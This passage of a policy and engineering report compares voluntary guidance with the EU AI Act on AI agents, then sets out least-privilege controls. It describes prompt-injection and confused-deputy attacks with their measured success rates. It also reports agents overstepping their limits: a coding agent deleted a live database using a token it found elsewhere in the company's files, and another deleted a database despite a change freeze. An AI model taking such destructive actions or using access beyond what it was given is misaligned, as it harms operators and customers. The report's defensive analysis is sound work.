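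For the invoice agent, under the first dimension, the manufacturer would decide before launch which suppliers the agent may pay and which systems it may reach. Under the second, the company would name the people who answer for the agent and give anyone who approves payments enough time and information to refuse one. The third covers the engineering, from design and testing to monitoring in use. Under the fourth, the accounts staff who work beside the agent would need to know its limits and stay able to process invoices by hand in case it fails.

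Version 1.5 added detail to all four. Baker McKenzie reports that the new version covers risks from several agents working together and treats the use of other companies' agents as a factor that makes harm more likely. It also separates the responsibilities of the company that provides a platform from those of the company that builds an application on it. This separation is relevant to whether the manufacturer or its vendor should answer for a failure, but a voluntary framework can only suggest how to divide responsibility, and the contract between them may divide it differently.

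To counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it, the new version also suggests that organisations monitor how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. Suppose a clerk approves 300 of the invoice agent's payments a day, spends two seconds on each and never rejects one. The clerk has formally approved every payment but is almost certainly not reading the invoices. The Financial Stability Board's draft makes a similar suggestion and adds that the opposite pattern is also a warning sign, when staff override an agent so often that its aims and theirs must differ. These figures are easy to collect, but few general duties would lead a firm to do so.

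Another addition helps organisations choose between kinds of technical control. The manufacturer could write "never pay more than £5,000" into the agent's instructions, but the limit would then depend on the model following it. If the payment system blocks larger amounts, the limit holds even when hidden text in an invoice has misled the model. IMDA also recommends managing changes carefully, because a small change to one part of a complex system can have larger effects elsewhere.

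Singapore's updated framework draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, and its case studies involve PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google among others, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The case studies are meant to help other organisations copy what worked, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Rajah & Tann's head of technology contributed some of the additions to the framework. Companies that volunteer a case study tend to have a success to report, so the collection is more useful as a source of methods than as evidence of how often those methods work.

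The FSB's final report includes a case from a large life insurance company. During testing, people manipulated AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The insurer learned this before the agents went into use. Other firms can now run the same test without waiting for a regulator to investigate a loss.

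### How much of the guidance is finished

The argument from speed holds for Singapore, which revised its framework within four months, and for the FSB, which went from draft to final text in about the same time. It holds less well for NIST. The table below shows the position in early December 2026.

| Document or programme | Status |
|---|---|
| SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls | Finished, but not written for agents |
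| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Finished and voluntary; written for AI in general |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | Draft, with a published summary of comments |
| Practical guidelines on agent identity | Not yet written |
| Control overlay for predictive AI | Annotated outline, published January 2026 |
| Control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents | Proposed |
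| AI Agent Standards Initiative | A programme of work, launched February 2026 |

NCCoE describes the identity project as a potential project and is still using comments to decide its scope and whether a practical demonstration would help. It would then draft a project description. It now takes feedback on a rolling basis.

An overlay selects controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. For an agent, it might explain how the least-privilege control applies to software whose next step nobody knows in advance. NIST published the concept paper for the overlays in August 2025. The only more detailed text it has published since then is the outline for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. In October 2026 the project's name changed to include "super intelligence", but the two agent overlays were still listed as proposed use cases.

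The AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols for communication between agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative itself contains no instructions for deployers, so a company that says it "follows NIST's standards for AI agents" is describing standards that don't yet exist, though it may well follow the general catalogue.

This record supports the case against early legislation, since a parliament could hardly settle the details of agent identity while NIST is still deciding what to study. But it also weakens the case for relying on guidance, which avoids the delay of passing a law but still faces the same technical uncertainty. Nearly sixteen months after the overlay project's concept paper, an engineer who wants NIST's advice on securing an agent still has to adapt controls written for other software.

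### Which tasks an agent should do

The sharpest disagreement is over which tasks agents should be used for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation might simplify or abolish the task instead.

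By that standard, the manufacturer should probably not have an invoice agent, or at least not one that can send money. The FSB's approach would allow the agent, with controls. Its draft covers agents that carry out transactions with customers' funds, which is not a low-risk task, and the final version asks for more intensive human oversight where the risk is higher. Finance firms already use agents for customer service, back-office work and fraud detection, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, and fraud detection alone involves a lot of sensitive data.

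IMDA has no blanket limit either. It asks each organisation to assess the risks of its own use, and it wants guardrails that do not stifle innovation, according to Marketing-Interactive. NIST has not said which tasks are suitable, but NCCoE gives "deploy code to production" as an example of what agents do. A bad change to production, the live system that customers use, can take it down. Two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, signed the cautious advice, while a standards body in the same government is preparing for much bolder uses.

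The bodies' different jobs explain much of this. A cyber agency deals with the consequences of break-ins and doesn't benefit when a company lowers its clerical costs. IMDA is responsible for both the growth and the safety of Singapore's digital economy. The Financial Stability Board points out that a firm that avoids AI may be worse at catching fraud, a risk that the cyber agencies' advice leaves out.

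There is also a tension in the cyber agencies' text, which limits agents to low-risk tasks but recommends that several agents and a person all agree before any high-stakes action. This is partly because an ordinary task can include a dangerous step, as when the patching agent deleted the firewall logs. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so they are writing partly for organisations that have already gone further than they advise. They present the limit as temporary, advising organisations to start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and extend an agent's freedom as evidence accumulates, while assuming that it may behave unexpectedly until standards and evaluation methods mature.

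The limit is clear enough to help a company that has not started, but it is less useful after that because the agencies do not define "low-risk". They recommend classifying each action by its likely impact and whether anyone can reverse it, which seems a better basis for a decision than the task as a whole. The invoice agent could then read the mailbox, match invoices to orders and prepare payments by itself, while a person released the money. The manufacturer would keep most of the saving, but payments would no longer go out at 2 a.m.

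US bank supervisors are also sorting AI uses by risk, but for a different purpose. The cyber agencies want agents to be given only low-risk tasks. According to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk AI because it needs the least attention from supervisors.

### Advice that nobody enforces

One objection to voluntary guidance is that only careful organisations follow it. A company that skips the recommended controls can launch sooner and charge less, and it may go years without an incident. In the cyber agencies' procurement scenario, the company gave its agent broad access to reduce friction, not because it lacked guidance.

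There is little public evidence of how many organisations follow any of this guidance. The large firms that commented on the FSB's draft responded favourably. JPMorganChase said it was strongly aligned with the approach, and GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets, welcomed the effort to promote consistency between countries. But a bank with staff to answer an international consultation already has people who manage technology risk, so its approval is not evidence that a small lender, or a manufacturer unfamiliar with the FSB, would follow the guidance.

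The guidance is easy for firms to apply selectively. The Financial Stability Board calls its draft practices a "menu" and leaves each firm to judge which ones are relevant. The final version has twelve practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI from selection to use. DIGIT reports that they are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and exposure to risk. This freedom is reasonable for a small insurer whose agent only sorts post, but a careless bank can use it to decide that its payment agent is low-risk.

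Organisations that follow the guidance get limited protection. In their disclaimer, the cyber agencies tell readers not to rely on the material in any particular circumstance and accept no liability for losses from doing so. A company that followed every recommendation and still lost its customers' data could show a court that it had made an effort, but the agencies have not promised that this would be enough. The FSB also warns that following its practices does not exempt firms from local law.

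Defenders of voluntary guidance have a good answer where the problem is ignorance. Many engineers who leave an agent with stored permissions have never thought about the danger, and they would not have learned of it from the threat of a fine. Guidance can also protect people who never read it, if vendors follow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address much of their advice to developers and vendors. If the vendor of the invoice agent ships it with narrow permissions and logging switched on, a careless customer gets both without trying. However, a vendor that makes its product stricter may lose sales to one that promises no interruptions.

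Supervisors may also use the guidance. The law firm Skadden expects the FSB's practices to influence how supervisors work, and advises financial institutions to compare their own governance with them (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). This gives the voluntary advice some of the force of the underlying duties for a bank, but not for the manufacturer, which has no such supervisor.

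Voluntary guidance therefore works best when the company using an agent bears the loss if it fails, and worst when others do. If the invoice agent pays a false invoice, the manufacturer loses its own money and has a reason to read the guidance. If the agent leaks its suppliers' bank details, the suppliers bear much of the loss, although they had no say in how the manufacturer set the agent's permissions, and none of the four bodies' guidance can make the manufacturer compensate them. Even Martin, who is wary of rushed legislation, told Scientific American that there is "no choice but to develop a system of accountability" for what agents do.

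## The case for putting the requirements into law

The main argument for binding rules is that guidance does little to protect outsiders such as the manufacturer's suppliers. A company decides how much to spend on controls based on its own losses, so when other people bear most of the harm, it will tend to spend too little even if it has read the guidance.

Suppose a mortgage lender uses an agent that wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty. The lender loses the profit on those loans and may never notice, while an applicant may lose a home. Having a trained person review the rejections would catch many of the errors but add, say, €20 to the cost of each application. A lender that pays for the review must charge more than a rival that does not, and borrowers comparing interest rates cannot see why. A law requiring both lenders to pay for the review removes the rival's advantage.

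Liability may not be enough on its own, because it depends on evidence that may not exist unless the law already required the lender to keep it. In theory, a lender that had to compensate every wrongly rejected applicant would hire a reviewer, but an applicant can only sue if they know an agent was involved and can show what it did.

Buyers cannot easily reward careful vendors either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of 30 agent products, in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Some developers may take precautions they don't publish, but customers can't consider those when choosing a product.

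### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides duties between deployers and "providers", the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name. The articles on logs, oversight and cybersecurity apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a mortgage, because the lender could lawfully delete the log before an applicant complained in the seventh month. The Act lists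 what a log must contain only for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people remotely. It does not specify whether a credit agent's log should cover tool calls or permissions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state (quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not require human approval of every action. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough when it is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. The agent would then need something like a confirmation prompt before it acts. Article 14 does not mention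 revoking credentials or cancelling queued actions, although a regulator could argue that a stopped agent whose loan offers are still going out has not reached a safe state.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, which describes prompt injection fairly well. Nannini and colleagues derive least privilege from this duty, though they cite it as Article 15(4), the paragraph on robustness. An agent that summarises emails has to read them but not send or delete them, so its connection to the mailbox should allow only reading, whatever the model is instructed to do. This is good engineering, but it is still an inference from the duty, and a provider could argue that it had made its agent resilient in another way, for example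 by filtering what the agent reads.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and monitor how the system works. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that although the Act requires providers to design and explain oversight measures, it does not clearly require deployers to carry them out. This may be too pessimistic where the instructions are specific. If they require the lender to have a person check every rejection, a lender that skips the check is not following them. But a provider that wants to sell its agent has a reason to keep the instructions loose.

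Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. Banned uses of AI carry fines of up to €35 million or 7%, and misleading the authorities up to €7.5 million or 1%. When setting a fine, authorities consider the technical and organisational measures the company had taken, so narrow permissions could reduce a fine even though the Act never mentions them. The fines go to the state. A wrongly rejected applicant can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation, but must seek compensation under other laws.

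| Requirement | Position in the AI Act | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Stated outright in Articles 12, 19 and 26 | The contents of the log, for most systems |
| Stoppability | Interruption and suspension stated outright in Articles 14 and 26 | Revocation of credentials, and any time limit for stopping |
| Least privilege | Inferred from the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 | Any mention of limiting an agent's permissions |
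| Verified identity | Not required | An identity for each running agent |

The nearest provision on identity is Article 49, under which providers register high-risk systems in an EU database. Registration identifies a product and the company behind it, so if a lender runs three copies of one credit agent, it will not show which copy rejected an applicant. An authority could argue that logs are not traceable when three agents share a key, but that too would be an inference. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists ways of identifying AI systems among possible safeguards, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it does not require model developers to adopt them.

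The gaps are partly deliberate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, rather than architectures. This keeps the law from going out of date, but it leaves engineers with some of the same uncertainty they would face under a general duty to have adequate controls.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

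The Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of AI systems and models are enough to cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary".

An agent can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex names specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit.

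Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), authorities would judge a provider's intended use for an agent by looking at its instructions, contracts and advertising together. If these present the agent as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. One line in the terms of service ruling out such uses would not help a vendor whose advertisements show the agent screening job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

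The invoice agent is not high-risk if its vendor sells it only for paying invoices, because Annex III does not list that use. It would still not be high-risk if it also checked whether corporate customers could pay their bills, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that assess only companies' creditworthiness.

A small change could make the agent high-risk. If the manufacturer adapted it to rate accounts clerks on how quickly and accurately they approve payments, the agent would be evaluating workers' performance, which is a listed use. Because the manufacturer had changed the agent's purpose, it would also become the provider under Article 25 and take on the heavier duties in Articles 12 to 15. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a 2026 amendment obliges the original vendor to help in such cases with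 technical documents and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for a high-risk use.

A credit agent might collect a person's payslips, calculate a score, decide on a mortgage and send the offer. Annex III lists the evaluation of a person's creditworthiness, so the agent meets the test. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor work within a listed use, such as narrow procedural tasks or preparation for someone else's assessment. The credit agent does not qualify because it makes the assessment itself. It also profiles applicants, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances or reliability, and profiling always rules out the exemption.

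A lender cannot avoid having its AI system classified as high-risk by having a person approve each decision, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't change the classification either. If one agent sorts the payslips, another calculates the score and a third writes the offer, the draft guidelines treat them as a single system because together they influence the decision.

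The draft's credit category is still narrow in places. It excludes fraud detection, and it excludes loans to companies even when the lender assesses the owner backing the loan. It does not treat a travel loan as an essential service, so an agent built only for travel loans could fall outside the category while scoring the same person from the same payslips as an agent inside it.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system, and an authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

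An agent outside the high-risk category may still come under other binding rules. If the invoice agent emails people at the suppliers, Article 50 of the AI Act requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Nannini and colleagues also point to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers standalone software as well as devices. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027 and require products to protect against unauthorised access, through measures such as authentication and access management, and to record relevant internal activity. These duties come closer to requiring least privilege and verified identity than anything in the AI Act, but they bind the vendor and not the manufacturer, and an agent offered purely as an online service may fall outside them. They deal with security, so they would not stop an agent from paying suppliers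 twice by mistake.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
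|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

A lender that runs a credit agent in December 2026 has almost a year before the Act requires it to keep logs or assign someone to oversee the agent. Systems on the market before a cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

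### AI laws outside the EU

Several other jurisdictions have binding AI rules that can reach agents, though none of the laws below was written mainly for them.

| Law | In force from | Duty most relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | A provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must act, for example by suspending the service, and must keep records and report it |
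| China: Measures for labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | A provider that supplies output without a visible label at a user's request must keep logs for at least six months |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Companies offering "high-impact" AI must have people manage and supervise it, and keep documents showing their safety measures |
| California: SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days |
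| California: AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously |

South Korea's law is the closest to the EU's. Its high-impact category includes loan assessment, so it could cover the credit agent. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large lender could treat as a minor expense, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. China's generative AI measures cover services offered to the public, so they would not cover an invoice agent that a manufacturer used only internally.

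AB 316 is the most useful of these laws to the people an agent harms. It prescribes no controls, but a Californian manufacturer whose agent leaked its suppliers' bank details could not argue in its defence that the software had acted alone. The suppliers would still have to prove the rest of their case, including that the agent caused the loss. None of the five laws requires least privilege or a separate identity for each agent.

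### Whether product rules fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk, and an obvious division of roles between the companies involved. Agents fit none of these assumptions well, because an agent may gain a new tool one day and call another company's agent the next.

The duty to declare a system's accuracy is hard to apply to agents. A vendor can test an image classifier against labelled pictures and publish the percentage it got right, but there is no set of correct answers for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, because it must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. An average score also doesn't show how much an agent's performance can vary. In a 2025 trial that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, an agent running an office vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more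 than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

They also doubt that the stop button will work well. Staff have to recognise in time that something is wrong, and there may be no safe state to return to once an agent has acted irreversibly. This is a fair criticism of relying on Article 14 alone, but a stop button recommended in voluntary guidance would have the same problems, and the Act at least obliges the provider to supply one.

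Gradual change is a harder problem. A provider must check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU product law developed this idea for separate events such as a software update. An agent that stores notes from each case may behave differently after a thousand cases, even if nobody has updated it. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose changes nobody can trace cannot lawfully go on the EU market. In April 2026 they described this as the current legal position, but after the postponement it will not apply to credit agents until December 2027.

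That conclusion can support a defence of the Act as well as the criticism that it doesn't fit agents. If a lender cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did when the vendor tested it, there is a good case for keeping the agent out of mortgage decisions. The vendor has ways to comply, such as limiting what the agent remembers, saving regular copies of its tools, memory and permissions, and retesting it when its behaviour moves outside set limits. These measures make the agent less flexible, but applicants gain little from flexibility in a credit agent.

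The defence is weaker where several companies are involved. The Commission's draft can treat linked agents as one system, but a lender that connects agents from three vendors may become the provider of the combination and would then need to explain the behaviour of models it did not build. The Act requires model developers to pass information down the supply chain, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider those disclosures too general for overseeing an agent in detail.

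### Cost and delay

The cost of compliance goes beyond keeping logs. Nannini and colleagues set out twelve steps for a provider of agents and count at least ten other EU laws that may apply to the same product. A large vendor can spread the cost of the legal work over thousands of customers, while a small one may decide not to sell to lenders. Oversight also reduces the speed and labour savings that customers pay for.

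Supporters can answer that someone bears these costs anyway. Without the reviewer, the lender saves €20 and rejected applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes. The Act's heaviest duties also apply only to listed uses, which spares the invoice agent's vendor most of the expense. This answer justifies spending on effective controls better than it justifies spending on overlapping paperwork, and the EU has partly conceded the problem with paperwork. Lewis Silkin describes the Digital Omnibus as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with acknowledged problems in implementation.

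The more damaging objection is that legislation is slow. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so more than six and a half years will have passed before the rules for credit agents apply. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a key reason for the latest postponement was that the technical standards meant to explain the duties were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the new dates give the standards committee time to publish them. It is reasonable not to penalise companies before they can find out what compliance involves. Voluntary guidance has also been slow, as NIST's unfinished work on agents shows.

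But the postponement also weakens the argument about competition. A vendor that prepared for August 2026 has already paid for logging, testing and documentation, while a rival that ignored the deadline has saved the money and lost nothing. If vendors expect further postponements, it makes commercial sense for them to wait, which a binding rule was supposed to prevent.

The law can at least adapt without a full new statute, because the Commission reviews the high-risk list every year and can add uses that fall within the eight existing areas and pose a comparable risk. The Commission could therefore cover a new kind of agent in lending or recruitment fairly quickly, but it could not add an agent that only pays a company's bills, even if that agent holds many suppliers' bank details.

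## Least privilege for software that chooses its own steps

Whether least privilege appears in a law or a guideline, someone has to turn "only the access the task needs" into a rule that a computer can check. This is hard for an agent because it chooses its steps while it runs, so nobody can list them beforehand.

Engineers disagree about how serious this is. Some think permissions only need to be finer and shorter-lived. A system can work out what access the invoice agent needs for the current invoice and withdraw it a minute later, even if nobody can predict what the agent will need in two months. Others reply that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access, an objection one reader posted under NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on identity and access for agents. For example, an agent with permission to pay a supplier can still pay the wrong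 bill.

Many agents have had neither kind of limit. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents by default ran as a single user with full access to every connected tool and all its data.

### How the controls work

The most familiar control gives access by role. The manufacturer defines a role such as "accounts payable" and issues the agent a token with matching scopes, which are labels such as "read invoices" or "make payments". The payment system accepts a request if the token has the right label. This is easy to run, but "make payments" covers every supplier and every amount. A clerk with that role would probably never use most of that access. NIST warns that an agent working from a broad instruction may try several routes to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. The access a clerk would leave unused therefore matters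 more when an agent has the role.

A tool allow-list names the programs an agent may call, and the surrounding software refuses all others. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends specifying versions too and regularly verifying that they are secure. But an allow-list alone does not limit how the agent uses a permitted tool. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that once a list includes a tool for sending money, the model can fill in any recipient.

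Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, put the missing details into the request for a token. The invoice agent's software would request a token to pay £4,200 to one supplier against one purchase order. The server that issues tokens checks the request against the company's rules, or sends it to a person for approval, and attaches the approved details to the token. The payment system then compares the actual payment with those details.

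A system issues a just-in-time credential when the agent needs it, and the credential expires soon afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate wants these for high-impact or privileged actions. An expired credential is useless to a thief who finds it in a log file, but a thief can still use one stolen before it expires unless the system checks who is presenting it.

A policy decision point decides whether to allow each action an agent requests. A gateway in front of the payment system sends it the agent's identity and the details of the payment, and forwards the payment only if the decision point allows it. Because the gateway checks every payment this way, a withdrawn permission stops working at once. The AuthZEN specification standardises the messages, so a company can use one decision point for tools from different vendors.

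Suresh and Gao (2026) built a decision point, described in *AGENTCAP*, that allows or refuses an agent's actions. Their sample banking rule lets an agent send money once, within 30 seconds, for a listed purpose such as paying a bill, and only after it has obtained permission to check the balance. The system also tracks where the recipient's details came from. It refuses the payment if they appear only in untrusted material, such as the text of an invoice, but can allow it if the user's own instructions also contain them. Each check they timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so delay is a poor reason to skip it.

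Rights should also shrink whenever one agent hands work to another. In AGENTCAP, a sub-agent's token must meet five conditions relative to its parent's:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource (such as a bank account), b the number of uses, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The marked letters are the sub-agent's values. An agent that can make three payments in the next minute and delegate twice more could let a sub-agent make one payment in the next 20 seconds and delegate once more. Because d must fall with each delegation, the chain must end. The gateway checks every link back to the original token, so cancelling the parent's token also disables the sub-agent's. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry similar limits across chains of people and agents.

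A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the computer. The other controls check requests made through approved tools. A sandbox also limits what the agent can come across by accident, such as a password that someone left in a file.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes five levels at which engineers can apply least privilege: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the details of the call are, what data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. The returned data is easy to overlook. An agent matching an invoice to an order doesn't need the supplier's full bank details, and keeping them out of its input prevents the agent from leaking them.

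### What a narrow token is worth

Suppose the manufacturer has 300 approved suppliers, a limit of £10,000 per payment and £800,000 in its account. The table compares the agent's standing access with a token for the £4,200 invoice.

| | Standing access | Token for one order |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers the agent can pay | 300 | 1 |
| Largest payment | £10,000 | £4,200 |
| Valid for | 90 days | 5 minutes |
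| Number of payments | Unlimited | 1 |
| Greatest possible loss | £800,000 | £4,200 |

With standing access, paying every supplier the maximum once would total £3 million, so the only real limit is the account balance. The narrow token cuts the maximum loss by more than 99%.

Much of that reduction comes from limiting the token to one payment. A short expiry does little by itself, because an agent stuck in a loop could send a payment every second. Over five minutes, that would be 300 payments of £4,200, or £1.26 million, which is more than enough to empty the account.

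The £4,200 limit is also per token, so a fraudster who could trigger a new token for each of 40 invoices a day would take far more, although each false invoice would have to match a real order.

It is harder to say who should set the amount. The purchase order was for £4,000, and the agent found the reason for the other £200 in a buyer's email. A decision point that checks only the order would refuse the payment. The manufacturer could allow payments up to 5% above the order, which just covers this case and adds £200 to the possible loss, or it could send every mismatch to a clerk. Issuing whatever token the agent requests would be a mistake, because hidden text in an invoice could influence the request, and even a narrow token could then authorise a payment to the wrong person.

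### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, an attacker gains a procurement agent's access to payments and contracts through a minor tool. The agent is a confused deputy. The attacker has no right to approve payments and doesn't need to steal that right, because carefully worded requests are enough to get the agent to approve them. The finance system then receives a permitted request from a trusted identity. Other agents make things worse because they have come to rely on the procurement agent's output and do not check it.

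An allow-list would not have helped, since the company had already connected the minor tool to the agent's workflow. A token limited to one purchase order would have helped a good deal with the payments, because the attacker could have released only money the company already expected to pay. It would not have protected the contracts unless the company had also written equally narrow rules for changing them.

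The agencies also suggest dividing the work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The agent that reads material from outside tools could not make payments, and the agent that pays would accept only requests in a fixed format. This limits what a hidden instruction can do, but the reading agent could still pass a false amount or account number to the paying agent in a valid request.

The scenario is hypothetical, but *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrated confused deputy attacks on multi-agent systems. Suresh and Gao tried nine ways of widening delegated rights or reusing them in an unrelated session, and AGENTCAP rejected all nine. They designed those attempts themselves, so the result shows that the mechanism works as its designers intended, but not that it would stop an inventive attacker.

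### Two deleted databases

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. It tried to resolve this by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway, using a token it found elsewhere in the company's files. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for the whole account, including deletion. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

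PocketOS's chief executive said that nothing had warned him how powerful the token was. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Those tokens limit access to one workspace, project or environment, but they don't limit which actions are allowed there. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data. Railway offers permissions for particular actions through OAuth, but designed that option for outside apps.

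Railway recovered the data. It also changed its programming interface so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. That delay would have saved the database even though the token had more access than it needed.

Nobody had given the agent the token for this task, so a review of its official permissions would have missed the danger. Either a sandbox without that file or a token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion.

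In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The freeze had not removed the agent's access. The user recovered the data by hand, and Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent experimenting with code would no longer work in the same database as customers' records.

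### Attacks prevented and tasks completed

Both agents had instructions that should have made them more careful, and experiments confirm that instructions are a weak control. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models an explicit list of permitted tools and forbade them to use any others, but up to 37% of adversarial attempts still got through. When a proxy, a program between the model and its tools, applied the list instead, unauthorised calls fell to zero. The design nearly guarantees that result, since the proxy refuses everything that is not on the list, and the result doesn't show that anyone can write the right list.

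Agents built on stronger models still need outside limits. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 prompt injection attacks against each of four models in two kinds of agent. On average, 91% succeeded against agents that chose one step at a time and 79% against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's.

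A system that blocked every tool call would stop every attack, so a useful experiment also has to count completed tasks. Several teams have used AgentDojo for this, a collection of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a system that writes an agent's permissions while it works. A language model reads the user's request and drafts rules for which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. After each step, the model can propose changes to these rules. A separate program checks whether a change would widen the agent's access, using logic rather than a model's judgement. Narrower rules take effect at once, and wider ones need approval. For the invoice agent, the rules might narrow to one supplier once the agent had identified the sender, while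 raising the limit from £4,000 to £4,200 would need someone's consent.

The table shows their results with those of Suresh and Gao. InjecAgent and ASB are two other collections of attacks.

| System, test and agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Tasks completed under attack, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
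| Progent, ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| AGENTCAP, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
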